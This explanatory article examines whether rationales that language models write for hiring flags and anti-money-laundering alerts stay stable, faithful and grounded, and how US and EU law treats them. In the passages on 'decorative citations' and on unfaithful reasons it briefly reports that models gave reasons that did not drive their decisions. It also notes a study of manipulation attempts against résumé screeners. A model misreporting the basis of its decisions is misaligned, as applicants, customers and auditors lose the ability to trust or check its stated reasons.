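# Auditor acceptance of model-generated reasons in employment and anti-money-laundering screening

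## What a risk flag is, who reviews its reasons, and why accuracy does not settle the matter

Employers use computer models to flag weak job applications, and banks use them to flag account activity that might be money laundering, the practice of passing off criminal money as legitimate income. A flag sets an applicant, customer or transaction aside for rejection, delay or closer review. Most flags come with a rationale, the reason given for the flag. Older systems build rationales from numerical scores for each input. In newer systems, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes them in sentences.

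Before using a system like this, an organisation usually requires it to meet an accuracy threshold, such as a minimum share of correct flags. Auditors, bank examiners, regulators and occasionally judges later read the reasons the system gives. They may find that running the same résumé through the same model again produces the same rejection for a different reason. People disagree about how much that should count against the system. Two invented cases illustrate the problem.

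### An applicant and a grocer

Dana applies for a job as a backend software engineer, someone who builds the parts of a program that users don't see. The employer wants backend experience and skill in REST APIs (connections through which programs exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. These requirements come from a test role in Roy, Majumdar and Deb's *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four language models as résumé screeners. Dana's résumé shows four years of backend work, plenty of SQL and API work, and one line about testing a billing service.

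The employer's software extracts the text from Dana's file and passes it to the model with the job requirements and the screening rules. The model returns a score of 52 out of 100. This is below the cutoff of 60, so her application gets a flag with the rationale "Limited evidence of automated testing." A recruiter reads the score and the rationale, skims the résumé and rejects her. The software keeps the score, the rationale and the rules in force that day. Seven months later, Dana complains, and someone has to review the file.

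Commercial products work in much the same way, with a person formally in charge. The *Operational readiness guide* from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, describes a screen that gives recruiters a match score, résumé highlights and a breakdown of the skills and criteria behind the score. The tool cannot reject anyone by itself. 8th Light, an employer that uses it, tells candidates that a trained recruiter reviews every application and documents the rationale. A file may therefore contain both the model's rationale and the recruiter's, and nothing guarantees that the recruiter reached theirs independently.

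The other case is a family grocery that deposits cash five times in nine business days: $9,400, $9,700, $9,200, $9,600 and $9,500, or $47,400 in all. US banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals that total more than $10,000 in a business day. Splitting up a sum to stay under that limit is illegal, and bankers call it structuring. (The limit may move. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill to raise it to $30,000, while Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order that extends reporting down to $1,000 for certain businesses in eight counties.)

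The bank's monitoring software has a rule for cash transactions just under the limit. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), gives a band of $7,000 to $10,000 as one example of such a filter. The FFIEC publishes the manual that US bank examiners share, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on the subject. The rule produces an alert, which is the bank's word for a flag.

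A language model then receives the alert with the transactions, the customer's file, the bank's policies and similar past cases. This design comes from Torres, Cheng and Hu's *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026; AML stands for anti-money-laundering). The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, writes a rationale, and cites each item of evidence for it. For the grocer, it recommends escalation: "Repeated cash deposits just below $10,000 suggest an attempt to avoid reporting." An investigator looks into the case and passes a recommendation to a decision maker, who files a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a US financial institution sends to the Treasury about suspected crime. A year later, a bank examiner draws a sample of cases that includes this one.

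When the grocer opened the account, a clerk noted in the file that the shop's insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. That would be an innocent explanation for the deposits. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, and four other agencies told banks in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer means to evade the reporting limit. The reason for the flag therefore matters, because the same five deposits call for a report if they suggest evasion but not if the insurance explains them.

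### Who reviews the reasons

A reviewer is anyone who judges a rationale after the fact. What a reviewer can discover depends on access to the stored rationale (the text saved at the time), the case record (the résumé, or the deposits and the customer's file) and the live model, which a reviewer can run again. Access varies between organisations, but the usual pattern looks something like this.

| Reviewer | Task | Usual access |
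|---|---|---|
| Model validator | Tests the model on behalf of the organisation that uses it | Stored rationales, case records and the live model |
| Internal auditor | Checks whether staff and systems follow the organisation's rules | Stored rationales and case records; the live model on request |
| Outside auditor | Does similar work under contract, sometimes on a single question such as bias | Whatever the contract provides |
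| Bank examiner | Inspects the bank for a government agency | Stored rationales, case records and validation reports |
| Regulator or court | Deals with a complaint, investigation or lawsuit | What the parties hand over, sometimes years later |

The FFIEC's examination procedures suggest that bank examiners follow one alert through the entire process. Examiners also sample customers, collect two to three months of account statements, and judge whether decisions to file or not to file were "supported and reasonable". They check whether the software has been independently validated, but none of the listed steps has them run it again. The FFIEC also calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on the bank's process than on individual decisions. An examiner who works this way could approve the grocer's file without learning that the rationale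 would be different if it were generated again tomorrow. If the bank had closed the alert without filing, the examiner might have no written reason to review, because FinCEN and the other agencies do not require one.

Hiring has no equivalent of bank examiners' regular inspections, and outside firms do some of the checking. According to its *Legal* page, Greenhouse has an outside firm, Warden AI, continuously audit its matching tool for bias. A bias audit typically compares results across groups of applicants, which an auditor can do without reading any rationales.

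Dana may also see the rationale about her, because Greenhouse lets employers export a packet with the match category and reasoning for a candidate, partly to answer candidates' requests for their data. The grocer will never see the rationale about him, because the law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

### Stability, faithfulness and grounding

A rationale is stable to the degree that it stays the same when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. It is faithful to the degree that it names what drove the model's decision, and grounded to the degree that the case record supports each of its statements. A rationale often has some of these properties without the others.

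A reason can be stable without being grounded or faithful. Suppose that every run of Dana's résumé produces the sentence "No SQL experience." The sentence is stable, but it isn't grounded, because her résumé lists SQL work under two jobs. It isn't faithful either if her low score actually comes from her graduation date. A reviewer who tested only for consistency would still pass it.

Suppose the rationale for the grocer cites the five deposits on Monday, a recent change of address on Tuesday, and the small share of card payments on Wednesday. All of these facts are true and in the file, but the model's recommendation depends on the shop's postcode and does not change when a tester deletes any of the cited facts. The rationale has only grounding. Torres and colleagues call such references "decorative citations", and their results suggest that this is a practical problem. They used synthetic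 bank data to test a system that had to cite retrieved evidence. The cited evidence contained the facts mentioned in 83% of the rationale's sentences. When they removed a key piece of cited evidence and ran the system again, it scored only 0.57 on whether the rationale and decision changed as they should.

The odd case is a rationale that is only faithful. If the employer's file converter drops a line from Dana's résumé, the text that reaches the model could show a two-year gap between jobs that isn't in the résumé she submitted. If the model rejects her because of that gap and the rationale names it, the rationale is faithful but wrong about Dana. On the next run, the converter could drop a different line, and the model could reject her for lacking a skill she has, with a rationale that again faithfully names the reason.

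Writers in this area do not all use these terms in the same way. What Roy and colleagues call "fidelity" is closer to grounding than to faithfulness, because it means that the stated reasons agree with the résumé, the screening rules and the permissions in force. They point out that this agreement does not establish what happened inside the model.

Judging stability also requires a way to tell a new reason from new wording. "Little testing experience" and "limited evidence of automated testing" are the same reason. Reason codes, which are entries from a fixed list of permitted reasons, let a reviewer compare two rationales without regard to phrasing. Hireology's *AI Match*, a hiring tool still in beta, does something similar when it labels each attribute the employer asked for as Found, Missing or Unclear. Dana's rationale would reduce to "automated testing: Unclear". If a second run returned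 "backend experience: Missing", that would clearly be a different reason.

Codes make comparison easier, but the reasons can still be wrong. Roy and colleagues deleted the evidence for three required qualifications from résumés, then had four models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models' detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

An employer might test its résumé model on 1,000 past applications and get 920 correct flags and passes, against a threshold of 900. If it deleted every rationale and repeated the test, the score would still be 920, because the test only compares decisions with known answers. A good score is therefore no evidence that anyone would find the reasons acceptable.

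The 92% accuracy score also describes all thousand applications together, so a reviewer can't use it to determine whether Dana's is among the 920 the model got right or the 80 it got wrong. The model's rationale is supposed to help by pointing to something in her résumé that a person can check.

In banking the gap is wider, since most alerts turn out to be false alarms. On the synthetic data in Torres and colleagues, only 18% of the alerts escalated by a simple threshold rule were truly suspicious, compared with 53% for their best system. A bank might reasonably welcome that improvement, but a reviewer who picks up the grocer's file still starts from roughly even odds and has to rely on the rationale to judge whether the alert is truly suspicious.

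If a model is right 99% of the time, any given flag is less likely to be wrong, and there is some evidence that the model is responding to something real, which lends its reasons some credit. But high accuracy is much less informative about which of several possible reasons produced the flag, because two models can reject nearly the same applicants for different reasons, one based on skills and the other on, say, the length of the résumé.

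The "known answers" can also be unreliable. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that earlier studies scored résumé models by their agreement with human ratings or past hires, and that human recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions. A model can therefore meet such a threshold by reproducing those decisions.

Accuracy does not even guarantee a consistent flag. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested six language-model set-ups on résumés that presented the same qualifications in several styles and layouts. They found a clear disconnect between how well a system identified stronger candidates and how consistent its decisions were across versions. The study did not examine rationales, but if an accurate system's flag can change with the layout, accuracy seems unlikely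 to determine the reason given for the flag.

Roy and colleagues compared assessments of the same résumé with and without an attempt to manipulate the model. New problems in the justification appeared in 8 of the 2,098 comparisons where the decision held, and in all 93 where the manipulation reversed it. The figure of 8 is only partly reassuring, because it counts inconsistencies with the evidence, rules or decision, and so would probably not include a switch from one true reason to another.

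### When instability comes to light

The most direct way to expose an unstable rationale is reperformance, in which an auditor repeats the original work and compares the results. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, lists reperformance alongside inspecting documents and questioning staff. It also requires auditors to resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence. The standard governs audits of financial statements, so it applies to Dana's file only by analogy, though the analogy is natural. When an auditor reruns her résumé, the score is 52 again, but the reason given is now "Limited backend experience," which differs from the original reason for her rejection.

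Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and setting the randomness (the "temperature") to zero does not always remove the variation. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran identical financial tasks 16 times per condition at temperature zero. Two small models gave the same output every time, while the largest model tested did so 12.5% of the time. Their main measure counts a single changed character as a difference, so it overstates how often the substance changed. Two experienced investigators would also write up the grocer's case in different words. Khatchadourian and Franco also argue that regulators demand proof of identical outputs, but this is their own interpretation, and it fits poorly with examiners' acceptance that filing decisions are subjective.

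A reviewer without access to the model can compare similar cases. If another applicant with four years of backend work and one line on testing passed the screening, or was rejected for a different stated reason, the reviewer can question the stated reason from the two stored files alone. This is the method most available to a bank examiner. The comparison needs care because even two grocers are never quite alike, and a small difference in the record may justify a different reason.

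An appeal can expose the problem by accident. Dana asks why the employer rejected her, and a staff member has the system generate a new explanation instead of looking up the stored one. The letter she receives is about backend experience, but the explanation on file is about testing. To her lawyer, the letter will look like an excuse made up afterwards, even if everyone acted honestly.

Software suppliers sometimes replace the underlying model, and the employer may want to know whether old decisions would still come out the same way. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of the same résumés. Those were separate models, some from different developers, so a routine upgrade would probably change fewer judgments. Roy and colleagues nonetheless treat a change of model, prompt or screening rules as something that can undo the basis for an earlier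 approval.

An organisation that generates each rationale once and stores it may never see the rationale vary. Storing it preserves the text the recruiter had when deciding, which a newly generated rationale would not. But the stored text is only one sample from a process that, as PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* warns buyers of its hiring software, "can produce variable results". *Thought Branches* (2025) sampled a model's written reasoning many times and grouped the results to learn which factors influenced its interview decisions. A reviewer with only the saved text and the case record can check whether the record supports the reason, but not how often the model would give it. Dana's file would look the same whether the model gives the testing reason on every run or on one run in three.

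## Which reasons an employer must be able to give

The employer rejected Dana over "limited evidence of automated testing", but in most of the United States a private employer generally doesn't have to tell an applicant why it rejected them. The newer laws on hiring software mostly require a notice that software was used, or statistics on how different groups of applicants fared. An employer usually has to give a reason only when an applicant brings a discrimination claim, and by then it may already have given two reasons. European law gives some applicants a right to an explanation.

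### Discrimination claims and the reason that changes

Federal law forbids employers to reject people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964), because of age if they are 40 or older (the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, or ADEA), or because of disability (the Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA). Employers rarely admit to such a motive, so most applicants have to prove it indirectly. The Supreme Court set out the usual way to do this in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973).

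Suppose Dana is 57 and believes an employer rejected her because of her age. She starts by showing that she was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that it then hired someone much younger. The employer must answer with a legitimate reason, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that this reason must be "clear and reasonably specific". Dana can then try to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a cover story.

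One standard way to show pretext is to show that the employer's explanation has changed. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), Sears had refused a Hispanic man a job in store security and had given different justifications at different times. A federal appeals court treated the inconsistency as evidence of pretext in its own right. This is common sense, since someone who remembers the true reason doesn't need to give a different one.

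The Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may infer discrimination from its falsity, together with the applicant's initial showing. They don't have to, as the Court had already held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), so a changed reason doesn't guarantee that Dana wins. But without the change, Dana's case might never reach a jury, because employers ask judges to dismiss weak cases before trial.

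Screening software could produce the same pattern without anyone lying if the stored rationale is about testing but the employer answers Dana's complaint with a regenerated one about backend experience. The answer matters more if she has filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes and asks the employer for a written response. Seven months after the rejection, she can still file in the many states where the limit is 300 days, but not where it is 180. Both sides see the mismatch when they exchange documents. When questioned under oath, the recruiter may remember neither reason and say that the résumé looked thin.

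No court appears to have applied the pretext doctrine to a rationale written by a model, so it is unclear how a judge would treat these facts.

The employer has some good points. Courts look at what motivated the decision-maker, and many ask only whether that person honestly believed the reason, even if it was mistaken. The recruiter read the stored rationale before rejecting Dana. The regenerated one didn't exist yet, so it can't have influenced the decision. The two reasons are also compatible, because an applicant can be short of both testing and backend experience. In *Tidwell v. Carter Products* (1998), another appeals court held that disclosing a possible additional reason late does not prove pretext, and in *Schuster v. Lucent Technologies* (2003), a third required that explanations actually be inconsistent before anyone infers dishonesty from them.

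A more fundamental objection is that inferring a lie from a changed story depends on how human memory and motive work. A program that picks its words partly at random will give different accounts whether or not there is anything to hide.

That last argument may hurt the employer more than it helps, though. If the model's stated reason changes from testing to backend experience when it is rerun on the same résumé, the employer will have trouble claiming that testing explains the score of 52. And if the recruiter mostly went by the score, the employer can't clearly explain why it rejected Dana. Jurors who hear that the company doesn't know its own reason can more easily accept Dana's explanation. The stored file from the applicant who passed with the same single line on testing would further weaken the employer's case, because courts also accept unequal treatment of similar people as evidence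 of pretext.

The danger seems greatest when the employer itself has given the regenerated text as its reason. An employer that answers the EEOC from the stored rationale and the recruiter's notes has given one account, even if the model could have written many others. EEOC rules already require employers to keep hiring records for a year and, once someone files a charge, until the matter ends. A stored rationale would very likely count as such a record.

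### Scores as consumer reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 could let Dana see her assessment before the rejection became final. Congress wrote it for companies that compile reports on people and sell them to lenders, insurers and employers, and most employers know it from background checks. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, written for employers, explains that an employer that intends to reject someone wholly or partly because of such a report must first send the applicant a copy and a summary of rights. The employer must then wait long enough for the applicant to dispute errors, although the statute doesn't specify how many days.

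After rejecting an applicant, the employer must send a second notice that names the company that supplied the report and explains how to get a free copy and dispute its contents. The notice must also state that this company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The employer could give those reasons, but the FCRA doesn't require it to, so applicants can see the report without learning how the employer used it.

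The dispute in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is over whether any of this covers software like the tool that scored Dana. In the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, filed in a California state court on January 20, 2026, two job seekers allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say it builds profiles from information applicants never supplied, such as social media and location data, and that employers often discard low scorers before a person looks at them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

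The claim depends on two definitions. A consumer report is a communication about, among other things, a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that someone expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased or even wrong, only that the company skipped the required procedures. According to an article in the National Law Review, damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants could claim between $10 million and $100 million.

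Eightfold denies the allegations. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its reply brief, filed in federal court in July 2026, it denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

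The plaintiffs rely partly on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the FCRA. Under that guidance, a company could become a reporting agency by using data from public sources or other employers to score workers. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*), but a court can still find the reasoning persuasive. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests a workable test, in which the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report grows stronger as the tool moves beyond organising facts such as job titles and infers a person's qualities. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against extending the statute to hiring software at all.

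Dana's case is weaker than Kistler's on the facts given so far. The tool that scored her read only her résumé and the employer's own requirements, which is close to how Eightfold describes its product. But if the FCRA applied, the agency would have to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An applicant who received one rationale in the copy sent before rejection and a different one after disputing it could argue that the agency had no such procedures. The agency would reply that both statements were accurate. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

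### Mobley v. Workday

Unlike the Kistler plaintiffs, the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have to show discrimination, but they can win without showing that anybody gave a false reason. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in 2023, and the case mostly concerns disparate impact. In such a claim, the applicants show that a practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate, and the defence has to justify the practice, typically as job-related and necessary to the business. (For age claims, the defence only has to show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.) The applicants don't have to prove a discriminatory motive, so they don't have to prove that a stated reason was a pretext for one.

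In an early ruling in 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on how far employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to the software.

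On June 22, 2026, Lin widened the case by ruling that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to Workday even for applicants who live and seek work outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that the company designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let a disability claim go forward. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the claim alleges screening tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and reject people on that basis. Lin dismissed on procedural grounds one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans. Workday told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

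Of the claims in Mobley, the disability claim bears most directly on rationales. If Dana had spent two years in cancer treatment and her résumé showed the gap, a rationale that read "two-year gap in employment" would be useful evidence for her. If the gap lowered her score but the rationale cited testing instead, she might never suspect that she had a disability claim. In this case, an unfaithful reason would harm her more than an unstable one. Instability could even help her, since the gap might appear in the rationale on the third or fourth run.

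Those runs may be hard to obtain. In late May 2026 a magistrate judge in the same case held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. The order did not concern written rationales, but an applicant who wants the stored text would probably have to ask the employer that holds it. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) cautions employers that the privilege does not automatically cover the facts underlying a bias study.

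Records have since become a central problem for the plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and each has to show that Workday's features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence of this for most members. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's other arguments, including that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Lin will hear the motion on March 9, 2027. A dated rationale in an applicant's file would show whether the software had assessed that person, even if the rationale changed each time someone ran the tool.

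### Colorado's notice

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* concentrates on notices and does not create a right to reasons, though it is easy to mistake for one. It applies to consequential decisions, including hiring decisions, made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that the legislature postponed and then rewrote before it took effect, and it drops that act's requirements for risk programmes and yearly impact assessments.

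The act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is both a more than trivial factor in making the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Dana's score of 52 almost certainly qualifies, because it put her below the cutoff. The act would not cover clerical uses, or a tool that only summarised her résumé for the recruiter, with no score or inference that affected the outcome.

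If she had applied in Colorado after the act took effect, the employer would owe her the following within 30 days of rejecting her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the software played in it
- a simple way to ask for more, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and to seek human review.

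An employer could satisfy the first item by writing, "Our screening software scored your application against the job requirements, and a recruiter considered that score before rejecting you." The sentence doesn't mention testing or backend experience, so it stays true whichever one the model gives as its reason. Under the current act, an unstable rationale would not make this notice late or false.

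The duty to offer human review is different, because an unstable rationale could put the employer in breach of it. On request, the employer must offer Dana a reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone with the authority to overturn the decision. That person must look at the primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. If one run gives testing as the main factor and the next gives backend experience, the employer can't be confident that it has told the reviewer what the principal factors were. It could reply that a good reviewer would read the résumé and reach an independent view, which is also what the act is meant to achieve.

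Dana could use the right to correct errors to have the employer fix factually wrong personal data, such as a job that the file converter dropped, but not to change an opinion, prediction or score. A rationale such as "limited evidence of automated testing" falls between fact and opinion, and the employer would presumably call it an opinion.

Employers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years after the decision. The act's examples are version identifiers, logs of changes and documentation of fixes. It doesn't mention stored rationales, so an employer might keep the version number and discard the rationale the recruiter read. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. In most cases, an attorney general who thinks a violation can be fixed must first give the employer 60 days to fix it. The act doesn't help the grocer, because it excludes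 anti-money-laundering controls.

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and those rules may set standards for describing the software's role. According to Epstein Becker Green, the state filed a draft on August 11, 2026 and took comments until October 26. The firm also warns that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may redirect its pending lawsuit against the earlier act at the new one within 28 days of the final rules. If the final rules set a demanding standard for the description, Colorado's notice could come closer to giving a reason.

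### California and the other notice laws

California has two easily confused sets of rules. The first, in force since October 1, 2025, applies the state's anti-discrimination law to "automated-decision systems" in employment. It creates no general right to an explanation, but it requires employers to keep data from these systems for four years. Epstein Becker Green points out that agencies judging a complaint may consider whether the employer tested for bias. If an employer changes its stated reason, that could still matter in a California discrimination case, on much the same reasoning as in a federal one.

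The second set of rules comes from the state's privacy agency and binds larger businesses from January 1, 2027. If a person asks, the business must explain the technology's logic well enough for them to understand how it processed their data to generate an output about them. The business must also explain how it used that output in the decision. In American hiring law, this comes closest to a right to the model's own reasons.

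The rules have a large gap, however, because they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid the rules by having a person who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the result. Dana's recruiter read the score and skimmed her résumé. Regulators will have to decide case by case whether skimming counts as analysis.

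If the rules do apply, a rationale that changes between runs becomes a legal problem. A business that answers Dana's request with a newly generated paragraph about backend experience is describing a second run of the model, but the rule concerns the output the business used. The business would be safer giving her the stored result and a general account of how the scoring works.

Other states require less. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, although the state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice must contain. Connecticut's notice, required from October 1, 2027, must include how the tool will assess personal data in reaching a decision. An employer can write this once for all applicants, without giving reasons for individual decisions. Connecticut also bars employers from using the software as a defence to a discrimination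 claim, so "the model varies" would be a poor answer to such a claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this provision the strictest of its kind in any state.

### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to make hiring decisions or substantially assist them. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Because the audit tests for bias, it may not reveal that the tool's reasons are unstable.

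The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate (the share of its members that the tool selects) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, like the one that assessed Dana, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median, and the law sets no minimum ratio for either kind of tool.

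Like other bias audits, this one does not assess rationales, so an employer can publish a good audit of a tool whose reasons are worthless. The audit may still reveal a problem that someone reading individual rationales would miss, since women could be failing at a higher rate even if the reason in each file is persuasive.

The law also lets candidates ask what kind of data the tool collects and where it comes from, but not why it scored them as it did. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day for each violation and cites a December 2025 state audit that criticized the law's enforcement.

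### The European right to an explanation

If Dana had applied in Vienna, she could have asked for something close to a reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in case C-203/22 on February 27, 2025.

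A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the check worked. The court held that the company must explain, in a form she could understand, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

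The words "actually applied" mean that the stated reasons must be faithful to how the score was produced. A well-written paragraph that cites true facts from Dana's résumé would fall short if those facts did not drive the score. Compliance is harder if the score or the reason changes when the employer runs the same résumé again. The employer would then have no sound basis for telling her, "With a second job that involved testing, you would have scored 63." It could still comply in other ways, such as running the résumé many times and reporting the factors that consistently changed the score.

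The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, decided in 2023), the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another party draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when a recruiter is involved but follows the 60-point cutoff nearly every time. When it applies, the employer normally has a month to answer.

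Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will cover more decisions in which a human takes part. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, such as software that filters job applications, and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027.

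No court has yet had to decide what the "main elements" of a decision are. If the recruiter rejected Dana because of the testing rationale, an honest answer would give that reason and describe the score. An employer that generated a new rationale for each request could give different main elements to two applicants with identical files, or to Dana if she asked twice, and would then have to justify both answers.

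### The duties compared

The table covers the duties an employer or its supplier could have when handling an application like Dana's. Banks face separate rules on the reasons they give customers and examiners.

| Law | What it requires, and when | Reason, notice or statistics | Could an unstable rationale breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law, intentional bias | A legitimate reason, once an applicant makes out an initial case | Reason | Not a breach in itself, but a changed reason can be evidence of pretext; untested for models |
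| US discrimination law, disparate impact | A justification for a practice that screens out a protected group, once the applicants show the disparity | Statistics, then a justification of the practice | No, unless the score varies too |
| FCRA, if a score is a consumer report | A copy of the report before rejection and a notice after it | Notice | Possibly, through the reporting agency's duty of accuracy |
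| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | A description of the software's role within 30 days; human review on request | Notice | Unlikely for the description; possible for the review |
| California employment rules | Four years of records; no general right to an explanation | Neither reason nor statistics | No, though a changed reason may count as evidence |
| California privacy rules, from January 1, 2027 | On request, how the technology produced the output and how the business used it | Close to a reason | Yes, if the answer describes a new run |
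| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit and advance notice | Statistics and notice | No |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | On request, normally within a month, the procedure and principles actually applied | Reason | Yes, if the explanation does not match what produced the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86, from December 2, 2027 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Reason | Yes, if the main element changes from one answer to the next |

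## Which reasons a bank must be able to give

The bank that reported the grocer doesn't have to explain the report to him, and the law forbids it to reveal that the report exists. Banks give most of their anti-money-laundering reasons to the government, whereas an employer that has to give a reason usually gives it to the applicant or to a court the applicant has gone to. If the bank refused the grocer's application for a credit line, however, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle him to the specific reasons, at least on request. Since October 2025, US regulators have been asking banks to document less of their anti-money-laundering work, while the EU is about to ask for more.

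### Who reads the rationale

The investigator is the first person to read the model's reason, and does so under time pressure. According to FinCEN, a bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR after it detects facts that may justify one, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. An investigator with a queue of alerts may well start from the model's sentence about the grocer and put something close to it in the report, which is the bank's own statement to the Treasury.

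The Bank Secrecy Act also requires an independent audit function. The tester can be an internal auditor, an outside firm or, at a small bank, an employee who has no part in the work being tested. The tester generally cannot report to the officer in charge of that work. Like bank examiners, testers typically review samples of finished cases to check whether the bank followed its own procedures and reached a defensible result.

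Police and prosecutors are usually the last to read the reason. FinCEN keeps SARs in a database that federal, state and local investigators search, sometimes years later. A detective who finds the report on the grocer has no access to the model and sees only one version of the reason, so she can't tell that it might have been different. Unstable reasons could still affect which reports she finds, because the SAR form has boxes for types of suspicious activity, including structuring, that work much like reason codes. Suppose the model gives structuring as the principal reason for one grocer and "unusual volume of cash" for another with the same pattern of deposits. If the bank's investigators tick the boxes to match, a search for structuring will miss the second grocer.

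### What the report must contain

The form collects names, account numbers, dates and amounts in fixed fields, and the bank explains the case in a free-text narrative. FinCEN tells banks to cover who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. For the grocer, nearly all of this comes from the account records, which show the date, amount and branch of each deposit. The model's rationale matters for explaining why the bank finds the deposits suspicious.

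The grocer's deposits are well above the $5,000 minimum for this kind of report, so the duty to file depends on the evidence of his purpose. A narrative that left out the clerk's note about the insurance could mislead the detective even if every sentence were accurate.

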